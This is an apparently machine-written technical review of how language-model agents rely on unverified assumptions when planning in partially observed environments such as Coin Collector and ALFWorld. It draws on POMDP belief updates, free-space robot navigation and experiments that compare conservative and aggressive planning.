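# Unverified assumptions in the plans of language-model agents that see only part of their environment

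## Partly observed worlds and what counts as an unverified assumption

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in an environment, such as a simulated house, a website or a computer's command line, and receives a description of what each action did. In most environments the agent receives only some of the facts about the current state, which researchers call partial observability. An agent that plans far ahead under partial observability often has to rely on unverified assumptions, which are things it has neither been told nor observed.

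*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a household task that shows the problem. A house has a living room, a bedroom, a dining room, a guest room and a hallway. The agent starts in the dining room and must put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet. The task text names all the rooms, furniture and objects, but omits which rooms adjoin and where anything is. Suppose the first observation lists the living room as the only neighbouring room, and the model plans to go to the living room, go to the bedroom, take the slippers from the wardrobe drawer, go to the hallway and put the slippers in the hall cabinet. The plan is sensible for a house, but the agent has never seen a door between the bedroom and the hallway. If the hallway opens off the guest room instead, the simulator rejects the move and the agent stays in the bedroom.

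### The interaction loop

The agent works in rounds. In each round, the model receives the task and the history so far, including failed actions, and outputs one or more actions. The simulator executes them in order until they run out or one is impossible. A possible action changes the state and produces a new observation. In the simulators of Huang and colleagues, an impossible action leaves the state unchanged and produces an error message. The next round starts from the state in which the last one ended.

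In conservative planning, the model plans only as far as given and observed facts support, while in aggressive planning it assumes a value for every missing fact and plans all the way to the goal.

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into reasoning, execution, feedback, environment transition, perception, memorization and belief update. This helps with diagnosis, because a mistake in perception or memory may become visible only when the agent acts on a later plan.

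Simulated environments suit this research because the simulator always holds the complete state. An experimenter can check each claim a plan relies on against the observation history, to see whether the agent had evidence for it, and against the simulator's state, to see whether it was true.

### The usual test environments

**MiniGrid and BabyAI.** MiniGrid is a grid world, a simulated environment in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built it as the basis for the instruction-following tasks in *BabyAI*. Each cell holds at most one object, and the agent can stand only on an empty cell or in an open doorway. By default, it sees a square of 7 by 7 cells in the direction it faces, and it cannot see through walls or closed doors. For each visible cell, the observation gives the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is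 open, closed or locked. The agent uncovers the rest of the grid by turning, walking and opening doors.

BabyAI adds instructions in a small subset of English. Its larger levels are mazes of nine rooms with randomly placed doors between them. The instructions may omit necessary steps. For example, an agent told to fetch a box may first have to find a key for a locked door that the instruction doesn't mention. Feedback is also sparse. According to *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023), some actions have no effect in some states, so an agent that walks into a wall has to notice that its view did not change.

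Experimenters can vary how much the agent sees. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) compares the default view with a 5 by 5 view and with the full grid. The full grid also replaces the agent-centred picture with a map in fixed coordinates, so a change in score with the full grid cannot be attributed to visibility alone. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Choukrani, Malek and colleagues (2025) give the model a text description of the entire BabyAI grid, so if the model plans a path through a wall, missing information cannot be the reason. BabyAI results therefore bear on unverified assumptions only when the study kept the limited view.

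**Coin Collector** is a text game in which the player walks through a chain of rooms to find a coin at the far end. Yuan, Côté and colleagues designed it in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018). The game accepts five commands: go north, go east, go south, go west and take coin. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (2021), each observation describes the structure of the current room. The player learns what lies beyond each exit, and where the coin is, only by walking there. In the hard mode, every room on the correct path also leads to two dead ends.

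The effect of a wrong guess depends on the task's settings. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses 40 rooms, a shortest path of 20 steps and a limit of 25 steps. A visit to a dead end takes two steps, so the agent can make at most two such visits and still finish within the limit. The prompt also tells the model that it can go only where the text indicates an exit or a door, so a move towards a side with no exit is a failure to use visible information.

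Later versions hide different things. *PDDLEGO* (2024) uses a version in which some doors are locked and the coin's location is unknown. Huang and colleagues tell the model which of nine rooms holds the coin but remove all 8 to 11 connections between rooms from the description. The missing facts are about passability, meaning whether the agent can move through a given cell, door or connection. The simulator follows the direction of a move and ignores the room name in the plan, so an agent that expects room 9 to the west may arrive somewhere else without an error message. This happened in 809 of 3,953 rounds of aggressive planning. In 805 of those, the simulator rejected a later action in the same plan, so the error from a false assumption can appear one or more steps after the move that relied on it.

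*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a set of simulated household tasks into text games, each with a matching three-dimensional version. The opening observation lists every receptacle the agent can walk to, such as drawers, shelves and a fridge, but not what is inside them. In a sample reproduced in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the list includes an armchair and a coffee table, and the agent must put a pillow in the armchair. It finds the pillow by going to likely places and opening them where necessary.

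When an action fails, the game prints "Nothing happens", whether the cause is a closed drawer, a misspelled name or an object that was never there. Shridhar and colleagues observe that an agent that always picks its top-ranked action tends to repeat the same mistake after this message.

The original ALFWorld hides objects but not routes, so it tests guesses about where objects are but barely tests guesses about doors. Its three-dimensional version even supplies a map of receptacle positions, which its designers acknowledge is a strong assumption. The five-room house described above is a modified ALFWorld that also hides the connections between rooms. Each observation shows the furniture in the current room and the names of adjacent rooms, and the agent may have to open a container to see inside.

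### The formal model and the belief state

The standard mathematical description of such environments is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has seven parts:

- **States (S).** A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the house, it fixes which rooms adjoin, where every object is and where the agent stands.
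- **Actions (A).** These are the moves available to the agent, such as going to a room or opening a drawer.
- **Transition function, T(s′ | s, a).** This is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. MiniGrid is deterministic by default, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.
- **Reward function, R(s, a).** This is a number that measures success. In MiniGrid it is zero unless the agent completes the task.
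- **Observations (Ω).** These are all the descriptions that the agent could receive.
- **Observation function, O(o | s′, a).** This is the probability of receiving observation *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*.
- **Discount factor (γ).** This number, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Definitions differ in detail. Lin and colleagues add a set of possible user goals, which makes eight parts. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, start with an ordinary decision process, which has states, actions, transitions and rewards, and make it partially observable by adding observations and an observation function. A 7 by 7 view, a text that describes one room and a list of closed drawers are all observation functions.

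Since the agent does not know the state, the best it can do is to keep a belief state: a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything observed so far. If the belief is *b*, and the agent takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum over *s* gives the probability that the action leads to s′, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

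Suppose the agent in the five-room house is sure of the whole layout except for which room opens onto the hallway. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the bedroom, 0.3 to the living room and 0.2 to the guest room. These probabilities, assigned before it looks, are its prior. It walks into the living room, and the observation lists no hallway. That rules out the living room layout and leaves a total probability of 0.7. The bedroom layout now has a probability of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and the guest room layout about 0.29. The agent has more reason than before to go through the bedroom, although it still has not seen the door.

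Most language-model agents do not calculate any of this. The model receives the history as text and produces the next actions. Lin and colleagues write the belief update for such agents as an unspecified function of the old belief, the memory, the last action, the reward and the new observation. Nothing guarantees that this function follows Bayes' rule, or that the model considers several possible layouts at once.

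### Three statuses for a cell or door

For planning a route, a simpler record often suffices. At any moment, each cell, door or connection has one of three statuses for the agent:

- **Known passable:** the task description or an observation establishes that the agent can move through it.
- **Known blocked:** the task description or an observation establishes that it cannot.
- **Unknown:** neither source settles the matter.

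The statuses describe the agent's evidence. In the simulator's state, a passage is either open or not. In the belief state, known passable means a probability of 1 that the passage is open, and known blocked means a probability of 0. An unknown door can have any probability in between, and it stays unknown even when that probability is high. The door between the bedroom and the hallway was unknown at 0.5 and is still unknown at 0.71.

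In MiniGrid, an agent knows how to open a closed, unlocked door but does not know what is in the cells behind it. It knows that a locked door is blocked for now. A plan that goes through the locked door relies on finding the right key, which is an unverified assumption if the agent has not seen that key. What the agent has observed can also go out of date, as in the Dynamic-Obstacles tasks, where obstacles move and a cell that was free a few steps ago may no longer be.

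The BabyAI software includes a hand-written expert bot, which Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues designed to record which grid cells it has seen, so that it uses only information it could have obtained by exploring. When it has not found a route or an object it needs, it adds a subgoal to explore and heads for unseen parts of the grid. A language model that receives only a running text history has no such record unless it, or the software around it, keeps one.

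### Unverified assumptions and other errors

An unverified assumption is a claim about the environment that a plan relies on but that the agent was not given and has not observed. A plan relies on a claim if the plan would not work as written were the claim false, so a guess about a room that the route never enters does not count. Claims that follow with certainty from the evidence do not count either. For example, if the agent knows that the hallway opens off one of three rooms and has ruled out two of them, it may treat the hallway's connection to the third as established.

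The definition does not cover whether the fact is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides a three-part framework for judging that. The reference world specifies what is true, through a set of possible states, a set of interaction histories and rules on which combinations are allowed. The view function specifies which part of that world the model can observe. The conflict policy specifies which source prevails when sources disagree, for example that the agent's own observations outrank a misleading signpost. An evaluator can use all three to label each claim in an output as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

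In the five-room house, the reference world is the simulator's state, and the view function shows one room at a time. The plan implies that the bedroom opens onto the hallway. This is an unverified assumption whether or not it is true, and it is also a hallucination if it is false. Hallucinations can also occur when no information is missing. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an agent misreads a web page whose code is fully visible to it, and tries to click a "Submit" button when the page contains only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

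The word "unknown" has two meanings here. In the framework, a claim is unknown when the reference world does not determine whether it is true. The state of a door can also be unknown to an agent because the agent lacks the evidence to determine it, even though the simulator specifies it.

To apply the definition to plans, evaluators must also decide what belief, if any, an action expresses. "Go to the hallway" may express a belief that the hallway is next door or be an attempt to find out. Liu and colleagues advise evaluators not to count "likely true" as "true", but a list of actions contains no such qualifiers. A false assumption in a plan is therefore weak evidence of what the model would assert if asked.

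Several other faults can produce the same rejected action, and they call for different remedies. The table compares them in the five-room house.

| Fault | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified assumption | The plan goes from the bedroom to the hallway before any observation has shown that they adjoin. | Neither the task text nor the history contains the fact. |
| Misreading what is visible | The current observation lists the guest room as the only neighbour, and the model plans a move to the hallway. | The current observation contradicts the plan. |
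| Forgetting what was seen | The agent found the wardrobe drawer empty, and a later plan takes the slippers from it. | An earlier observation contradicts the plan. |
| Reasoning badly from true beliefs | The agent has the slippers and knows that the cabinet is closed, but the plan never opens it. | The facts are right and the steps cannot work. |
| Breaking an instruction | The agent puts the slippers in the entryway drawer. | The facts are right and the steps work, but the task asked for something else. |

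Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish false beliefs about the environment from poor plans based on correct beliefs and from ignored goals, and they call only the false beliefs hallucination. The survey by Lin and colleagues uses the word more broadly, for errors in reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication, so hallucination rates from different studies may not be comparable. *HalluWorld*, the companion benchmark by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), tests models with questions set in MiniGrid worlds, chess and computer terminals. It scores perception, memory, causal reasoning and uncertainty separately. The strongest models were far better at reading the current view than at predicting the effects of actions.

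The separation changes how one reads a failure count. Huang and colleagues classified every failed attempt by the models that wrote formal descriptions of Coin Collector. One model, DeepSeek-Flash, averaged 3.11 failed attempts per problem when it planned aggressively without any statistics about the layout. Of these, 2.11 came from assuming connections it had not observed, 0.67 from contradicting a connection it had been given or had observed, 0.29 from a wrong record of its location and 0.04 from faulty code. With conservative planning, the same model averaged 1.59 failures, of which 1.52 came from a wrong record of its location. Conservative planning removed all the failures caused by assumed connections, but the total fell by only about half because errors in tracking the agent's position increased.

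### Planners, formalizers and the closed-world assumption

Language models produce plans in two main ways. As a planner, the model writes the actions itself. As a formalizer, it writes a formal description of the problem, and a separate program called a solver computes the actions from it.

Formalizers usually write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of objects and the available actions, including the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. For Coin Collector, the domain file might allow a move between two rooms only if they are connected, and the problem file would list the connections. The solver searches for a sequence of actions from the starting facts to the goal.

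Classical PDDL follows the closed-world assumption, under which any fact the file does not state counts as false. This is harmless when the file is complete, as it is when ALFWorld's designers use PDDL to describe each household scene for the simulator. An agent that sees only part of its environment writes its file from incomplete evidence. If it leaves out the unseen door between the bedroom and the hallway, the solver treats the way as blocked, even though the agent does not know whether it is. If it includes the door, the solver treats it exactly like a door the agent has walked through. Classical PDDL has no way to mark a fact as unknown, which is why Huang and colleagues describe uncertain beliefs as difficult to represent in it.

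If a formalizer uses only observed facts, there may be no route to the goal, or it may be unable to state the problem. In *PDDLEGO*, for example, the model cannot write a problem file for picking up a coin whose location is unknown. The method falls back on a nearer goal, entering a room the agent has not visited. Each new room adds facts to the file until they include the coin's location.

Planners are not bound by the closed-world assumption, but their assumptions are harder to find. If a formalizer assumes that a door exists, the door appears as a line in the problem file, and a researcher can compare that line with the observation history. If a planner makes the same assumption, the researcher has to infer it from a move that would be impossible without the door. An assumption about an object's location may show only in which drawer the planner chooses to open first.

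## When acting on an assumption is sound, and how a coherent plan can still be false

A plan that relies on several unverified assumptions works only if all of them are true. If there are n assumptions, each true with probability p, and they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true does not change the odds of the others, then the plan works with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, that probability is about 0.51 for three assumptions and 0.41 for four. An agent can therefore be right that each door on its route is probably open but wrong to expect to get through all of them.

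The layout statistics that Huang and colleagues give to some models in Coin Collector are about this strong. Room 1 is directly north of room 9 in 84% of layouts, and room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86%. If the two facts were independent, a plan to go from room 9 through room 1 to room 2 would work in about 72% of layouts.

However, doors in the same building are rarely independent. Suppose half of all houses have an open design, in which each door is open with probability 0.95, and the other half have a closed design, in which each door is open with probability 0.65. An agent that does not know the design gives any single door a probability of 0.8. The probability that three doors are all open is the average of 0.95³ and 0.65³, which is about 0.57, compared with 0.51 if the doors were independent. In the extreme case, where a single hidden fact determines whether all the doors are open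 or all are closed, the plan works with probability 0.8 however many doors it uses.

Correlation also affects what the agent should conclude from a failure. If the first door turns out to be blocked, the probability that the house has the open design falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the probability that the next door is open falls from 0.8 to 0.69. An agent that replaces only the failed step and trusts the rest of its plan as much as before ignores this lower probability.

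Assumptions can also be incompatible even when each is possible on its own. In the five-room house, the hallway connects to exactly one room, so a plan that enters the hallway from the bedroom and leaves it for the guest room cannot work. If a plan needs three assumptions to be true, each with probability 0.8, and the agent knows nothing about how they depend on each other, the plan's chance of working may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

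### When to look first

An agent can often check an assumption before acting on it, for example by walking to a spot from which it can see the door. Let c be the cost of looking and L the extra cost of discovering too late that the assumption is false. An agent that acts without looking loses (1 − p) × L on average. An agent that looks pays c every time and avoids that loss. It should therefore look when

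c < (1 − p) × L

or, equivalently, when p is below 1 − c/L. The rule supposes that a look settles the matter. L includes only what the look would have saved. If a blocked door forces the agent to take a longer route whether or not it looked first, the longer route does not count towards L.

Suppose a door is five steps away, at the end of a side passage. The agent can see down the passage from a corner, but going there first adds two steps. If it walks straight to the door and finds it blocked, it wastes ten steps, five each way. The break-even probability that the door is clear is therefore 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. At 0.9, the expected waste from not looking is one step, so the agent should go straight to the door. At 0.7, it is three steps, so the agent should look first.

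Now suppose the door locks behind anyone who passes through it, and the agent fails the task if the hallway is not on the other side. If failure is as bad as 1,000 wasted steps, the break-even probability rises to 0.998. Even an agent that is 99% sure should take the two steps to look, because going through without looking has an expected loss of ten steps. If no finite number of steps would make up for the failure, the agent should look if it has any doubt. If it cannot look, it has to compare the risk of going through the door with taking a safer route or stopping to ask.

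Real tasks usually fall between these cases. *Tru-POMDP*, by Tang, He and colleagues, describes a planner for household robots that deducts 5 points for a manipulation such as opening a drawer, up to 27 for driving to it, and 100 for attempting an impossible action. With these penalties, opening a drawer within reach to check it is worthwhile when p is below 0.95. If the robot must first cross the kitchen, the penalty for checking rises to 32 and the threshold falls to 0.68. The planner itself searches ahead through possible actions and observations instead of applying this simple rule, so it also accounts for how a look now could help with later steps.

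One look may settle several assumptions at once. Suppose the route has three doors, each independently open with probability 0.9. The first blocked door the agent reaches wastes ten steps, wherever it is, and a look takes two steps. Checking only one door saves one step on average, which is less than the look takes. But the probability that at least one door is blocked is 0.27, so a look that shows all three saves 2.7 steps on average. An agent that judges its assumptions one at a time would skip this look, even though it is worthwhile.

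For a language-model agent, looking can also mean another call to the model, which takes time and money. Huang and colleagues recommend planning on assumptions where reliable statistics are available and mistakes are easy to undo, as on a website with a known structure, where the agent can reverse a wrong click. Where failures are serious or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory protocol, they recommend conservative planning. They tested neither setting and are extrapolating from two simulated domains.

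How well the rule works depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. An agent that treats a likely fact as certain sets p to 1, which makes its expected loss from acting zero whatever L is. It will therefore never check the fact, even before an action it cannot undo.

### The free-space assumption in robotics

Roboticists have long used the free-space assumption, though they know it is false in many places. Under this assumption, a robot treats every cell it has not observed as passable, plans a shortest route to the goal and follows it until it finds an obstacle in the way. It then adds the obstacle to its map and plans again. *Greedy On-Line Planning* (Koenig, 2002) calls this assumption-based planning and explains that it is appealing because preparing for every contingency takes too long. Ten doors that could each be open or closed allow 1,024 layouts, and under the assumption the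 robot plans for only one.

The best-known planners of this kind are D\*, which Anthony Stentz developed in the 1990s, and D\* Lite, which Koenig and Likhachev (2002) introduced in *D\* Lite*. D\* Lite is a simpler program that moves the robot in the same way. It gives each step between neighbouring cells a length of one unless the step is known to be blocked, and calculates distances backwards from the goal. The robot moves to the neighbouring cell with the shortest remaining distance and checks the cells around it. When the robot finds a blocked cell, D\* Lite sets the length of any step into that cell to infinity and recalculates only the changed distances that matter for the route.

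In a small example from Koenig and Likhachev's *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, a robot in cell B1 of a grid has to reach E3 and can move diagonally. The shortest route appears to run through C1 and D2. The robot moves to C1, finds D2 blocked, plans a new route through D1 and E2, and reaches the goal. The first plan was false, but the mistake added at most one step to the robot's route.

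A robot that instead treated unknown cells as blocked would plan around them or conclude that there was no route. It would have no reason to go near those cells and might never learn that they were free. The free-space assumption leads the robot to the unknown cells on its route, so it discovers the mistakes that affect that route.

The method can fail to reach the goal, but according to Koenig it succeeds if a route exists and the environment is safely explorable, meaning the robot can still reach the goal whatever it has done so far. Koenig and Likhachev explain why this holds on a grid where each step is either possible or impossible. Each time the robot fails to complete its planned route, it learns the true status of at least one step. It can learn this only once for each step, and there are finitely many steps, so it must eventually reach the goal or establish that no route exists.

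Momentum can break the guarantee, as a trapdoor would, because a fast-moving robot may be unable to stop by the time it sees a wall. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will hit something whatever it does next. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) requires that a robot never enter such a state with respect to any space it has not observed. A robot can meet this requirement and still choose its overall route optimistically, provided it can always stop within the space it has seen.

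### How much the free-space assumption can cost

In *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, Mugdal, Tovey and Koenig bound the number of moves that free-space planning takes in the worst possible terrain. Their robot learns whether a cell is blocked only by trying to enter it. If the map has n cells, blocked or free, they prove that D*, which plans this way, needs at most on the order of n log n moves on a grid and n log² n on any graph. In some terrains it needs at least on the order of n log n / log log n. A robot that explored systematically, backtracking at each dead end, would need fewer than 2n moves. Free-space planning can therefore do worse than systematic exploration, but only by a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the map.

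*Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1997) had earlier concluded that the method offers good guarantees on grids but is not the best possible in general. *Improved Analysis of D\** (Tovey, Greenberg and Koenig, 2003) then showed that the lower bound is no smaller on grids. These results concern the worst possible terrain. In Koenig's experiments, the distances were small even where obstacles were common and the assumption was often false.

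A different measure compares the robot's path with the shortest route it could have taken if it had known the map. This measure is usual for the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller has a complete road map, but up to k roads are blocked and the traveller discovers each blockage only on reaching one end of the road. The free-space strategy, which this literature calls greedy, always takes the shortest route not yet known to be blocked. *The canadian traveller problem and its competitive analysis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2008) proves that the greedy path can be up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 times as long as the shortest open route, or 15 times as long with three blockages. Returning to the start after each blockage limits the factor to 2k + 1, or 7 with three blockages, and no strategy without random choices can guarantee a lower factor on every road map.

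The greedy strategy does better on ordinary grids, but a simple wall can still force it into a long detour. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) gives an example in which the goal is three steps from the start, with a wall in between. A five-step route runs round one end of the wall. The traveller finds both the direct way and the connection towards the near end blocked, so it turns towards the far end. At each step the next gap appears to be the shortest way through, but it too is blocked. With k blockages the traveller walks 2k + 1 steps, so 100 blockages lead to a walk of 201 steps, about 40 times the necessary distance. The same paper gives a strategy that turns back when the route in its current direction becomes too long. Its path is longer than the shortest open route by a factor on the order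 of √k at most, and no strategy without random choices can improve on that order. Xu and colleagues show that when blockages are few compared with the distance to the goal, the greedy strategy takes at most about three times the necessary distance on a grid.

All these bounds assume that the robot knows where it is, that its sensors are right about the cells they report, and that a failed move leaves it where it was. They also assume that blockages do not appear or disappear while it travels, and that it can go back the way it came. Some versions of the Canadian Traveller Problem let the traveller inspect a distant road at a penalty, so it must again choose between inspecting first and setting out without checking.

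### Assumptions that a language model does not mark or revise

Like D* Lite, a language model that plans aggressively assumes whatever it needs to reach the goal. But D* Lite's assumption was stated in advance, and the program applies it the same way to every unknown cell. When the robot finds an obstacle, the program changes the map and keeps the change.

A language model has no such rule. Huang and colleagues note that an aggressive agent never outputs its hypothesis about the unseen state separately. A list of moves or a PDDL file doesn't show which connections were assumed and which were observed, so a reader cannot tell which steps need checking.

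Models also revise their assumptions unreliably. After receiving the layout statistics, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes wrote a high-probability connection back into its file although it had already observed that the connection was absent. This undermines the argument that free-space planning must end, because that argument requires the robot to drop each assumption permanently once it proves false, and a model that restores one can run into the same wall again.

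For comparison, Huang and colleagues wrote a conventional program that guesses as freely as the aggressive models. It fills in the missing connections according to a fixed order of rooms and directions, then plans all the way to the coin. When the simulator rejects a move, the program removes the assumptions that the new observations contradict and draws another map. Its guesses had no basis in the statistics, and its first plan solved only 3% of the 100 problems, but the program eventually solved all of them, in an average of 5.99 attempts. The language models needed fewer attempts on average, so their guesses were more useful. Still, an agent can reach the goal even with bad guesses if it reliably discards them.

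Tang and colleagues raise a similar objection to language-model planners in household robotics, which they say depend on implicit, unverified hypotheses and can fail badly when these are wrong. They also criticize systems that state a single most likely hypothesis and plan only for that one. Their own planner keeps several weighted possibilities.

### Plans that allow for more than one possibility

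Classical planning research offers two ways to avoid relying on a single guess. Both start from the set of all states the agent considers possible. **Conformant planning** searches for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set, without any observations. **Contingent planning** produces a branching plan, in which the agent's observations determine its next action.

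Suppose an agent is in a room with a left door and a right door, both of which lead to the corridor it is trying to reach. Exactly one door is locked, and the agent does not know which.

If the agent holds a key that fits both doors, it can follow a conformant plan in which it turns the key to the unlocked position in the left door and then goes through. Turning the key unlocks the door if it was locked and changes nothing if it was already unlocked, so the agent reaches the corridor either way without having to find out which was true.

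Without the key, going left fails in one of the two states and going right fails in the other. The agent can use a contingent plan instead: try the left handle, go through the left door if the handle turns, and otherwise go through the right door. An aggressive planner would assume that the left door is unlocked. If that door is locked and a failed attempt is harmless, the planner will then try the right door, which is much the same as following the contingent plan. The contingent plan matters when a failed attempt does damage, for instance if pushing a locked door sets off an alarm and the agent could have looked at the lock first.

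Both approaches can require a lot of computation. A conformant plan may not exist, and a contingent plan may need a very large number of branches. Finding the best strategy for the Canadian Traveller Problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Huang and colleagues note that, in practice, existing conformant and contingent planners also need a complete, hand-written model of the domain.

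The guarantees also cover only the states in the set. If both doors are locked, the contingent plan fails no matter how carefully the planner worked out its branches, because the agent still relied on the unverified assumption that one of the doors is open.

### Why a coherent plan can be false

In a coherent plan, each action is possible after the ones before it, and the last one achieves the goal. Solvers guarantee coherence, and a model can be asked to check for it. Neither the guarantee nor the check shows that the plan will work in the environment.

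In the five-room house, an agent that has looked in the living room gives the connection between the bedroom and the hallway a probability of 0.71. A formalizer that plans aggressively then proceeds as follows:

1. It writes a problem file that contains the observed facts and adds a connection between the bedroom and the hallway.
2. The solver reads the file and finds a plan: go to the bedroom, take the slippers, go to the hallway and put them in the cabinet.
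3. A checking program runs the plan against the same file. The file lists the connection, so the move to the hallway is possible, and every other step works as well. The plan passes.
4. The agent carries out the plan. If the hallway opens off the guest room, the simulator rejects the move.

Nothing in the first three steps depends on where the hallway really is. The plan would pass if the connection existed, and it would pass if it did not. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the probability unchanged:

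Pr(connection | plan passes) = (1 × 0.71) / (1 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.29) = 0.71

Huang and colleagues describe the solver's plan as sound with respect to the model's own PDDL description. The plan is guaranteed to work if the description is true, but the solver cannot check the description because it has no access to the environment.

The same problem affects a language model that reviews its own plan. When asked whether the bedroom leads to the hallway, it is likely to draw on the same expectations about houses that led it to assume the connection. Generating five plans and finding that they agree helps little, since all five may share one mistaken expectation.

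Coherence checks can still catch a plan that puts slippers into a closed cabinet, or a file that places the agent in the wrong room for its own next move. Comparing either with the observation history can also expose assumptions that are contradicted or unsupported. But several maps usually fit everything the agent has seen, and a solver will find a coherent plan for every one that contains a route. A check provides evidence about a door only if its result is likely to depend on whether the door is there, so in practice the agent has to look at the door or try it.

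Reaching the goal is better evidence, but it tests only the parts of the map that the route used, and an agent can arrive by luck. Such luck appears to be rare in Coin Collector. Among 1,141 successful rounds of aggressive planning, Huang and colleagues found only four in which a move led to a different room from the one named in the plan.

### The reply that some assumption is unavoidable

An agent cannot verify everything before it acts, so making assumptions is not necessarily a fault. Even a conservative planner assumes that a door it saw open a minute ago is still open, that the simulator's messages are accurate and that an action will have its usual effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even their conservative agents may have been guided by what the model knew about houses when choosing among exits they had observed. Free-space planning in robotics also shows that assuming a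 great deal can be a sound policy.

The reply is correct, but it does not fully excuse the slippers plan. The plan would be reasonable if the agent recorded the connection between the bedroom and the hallway as assumed, compared the effort of a wasted trip with the effort of looking, and dropped the connection for good once an observation contradicted it. The agent's mistake was to omit these steps. It cannot take them for every assumption it makes, because it could never list all its assumptions. Under the rule for looking first, it needs to take them only for assumptions that are doubtful, would have serious consequences if wrong, and are easy to check. A connection it has never seen, at the end of a long walk, is a better candidate than the assumption that the floor will hold.

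## Experiments that control how far a plan runs past what has been observed

To compare conservative and aggressive planning, an experimenter has to vary how far the plan may run ahead of the evidence while keeping the task and model the same. Huang and colleagues did this with 100 Coin Collector problems and 100 problems in the modified ALFWorld houses. They tested three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, each as a planner and as a formalizer.

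The prompts set the strategy. The aggressive prompt warns that information might be missing, "in which case you should infer what is missing". The conservative prompt tells the model not to assume anything and to choose a nearer subgoal if it cannot solve the whole problem with the information it has.

### The Coin Collector problems

The text gives the model its starting room and the coin's location among nine numbered rooms, but omits every connection between rooms. The shortest route to the coin takes two moves in 42 problems, three in 30, four in 13, and five or six in the remaining 15. In a control condition, the text lists all the connections and the model gets one attempt.

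An attempt lasts until the agent takes the coin or the simulator rejects an action. If an attempt fails, the agent starts the next one from wherever it is. The limit on attempts is one more than the number of hidden connections, so 9 to 12 depending on the problem.

An aggressive planner calls the model once per attempt, because each call produces a plan that runs all the way to the coin. A conservative planner calls the model again whenever it completes one stretch of its plan without trouble, so it can make many calls within one attempt. A new attempt starts only when an action is rejected.

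### One problem under both strategies

In a sample problem from the study, the agent starts in room 4 and the coin is in room 7. Suppose, for illustration, that room 4 has exits west to room 9 and north to room 5, that room 6 is north of room 5, and that room 7 is west of room 6. The agent's first observation shows only the exits to rooms 9 and 5.

An aggressive planner might respond with a complete plan: go north to room 5, north to room 6, east to room 7, and take the coin. The agent has observed only the first of these connections. The guess about room 6 happens to be right, so the first two moves succeed, but the simulator rejects the move east because room 6 has no exit on that side. By now the agent has seen that room 7 is to the west, and its second plan reaches the coin. The agent has used two model calls and made one failed attempt.

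A conservative planner goes north to room 5 and looks. It sees room 6 to the north, goes there and looks again. It sees room 7 to the west, goes there and takes the coin. This takes three calls, with no failed attempts. If it had tried room 9 first, it would have wasted two moves and one call on a dead end, but still had no failed attempts, since the simulator accepts any move along a real connection.

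The formalizers differ in the same way. An aggressive formalizer writes a PDDL file with enough connections for a route to room 7, whether or not they have been observed. A conservative one lists only the observed connections, sets a goal such as reaching room 5, and extends the file after each observation. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, by Gong, Zhu and colleagues, proposed a similar method earlier.

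### Planners without layout statistics

The table gives averages per problem for the planners when all connections were hidden.

| Model | Strategy | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Conservative | 100% | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| | Aggressive | 99% | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Conservative | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
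| | Aggressive | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Conservative | 100% | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| | Aggressive | 100% | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.62 | 2.62 |

Without statistics, both kinds of planner solved nearly every problem. The conservative planners almost never failed an attempt, while the aggressive planners failed about three times per problem. With the full map in the prompt, both kinds solved 98% to 100% of the problems in their single attempt, so the failures came from the missing connections and not from an inability to plan a route.

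The aggressive planners gained little in return, making 3%, 17% and 19% fewer calls than the conservative planners, in the order of the table. The room numbers don't show which rooms are adjacent, so a model's first guess is close to arbitrary, and it learns much of the layout from rejected moves.

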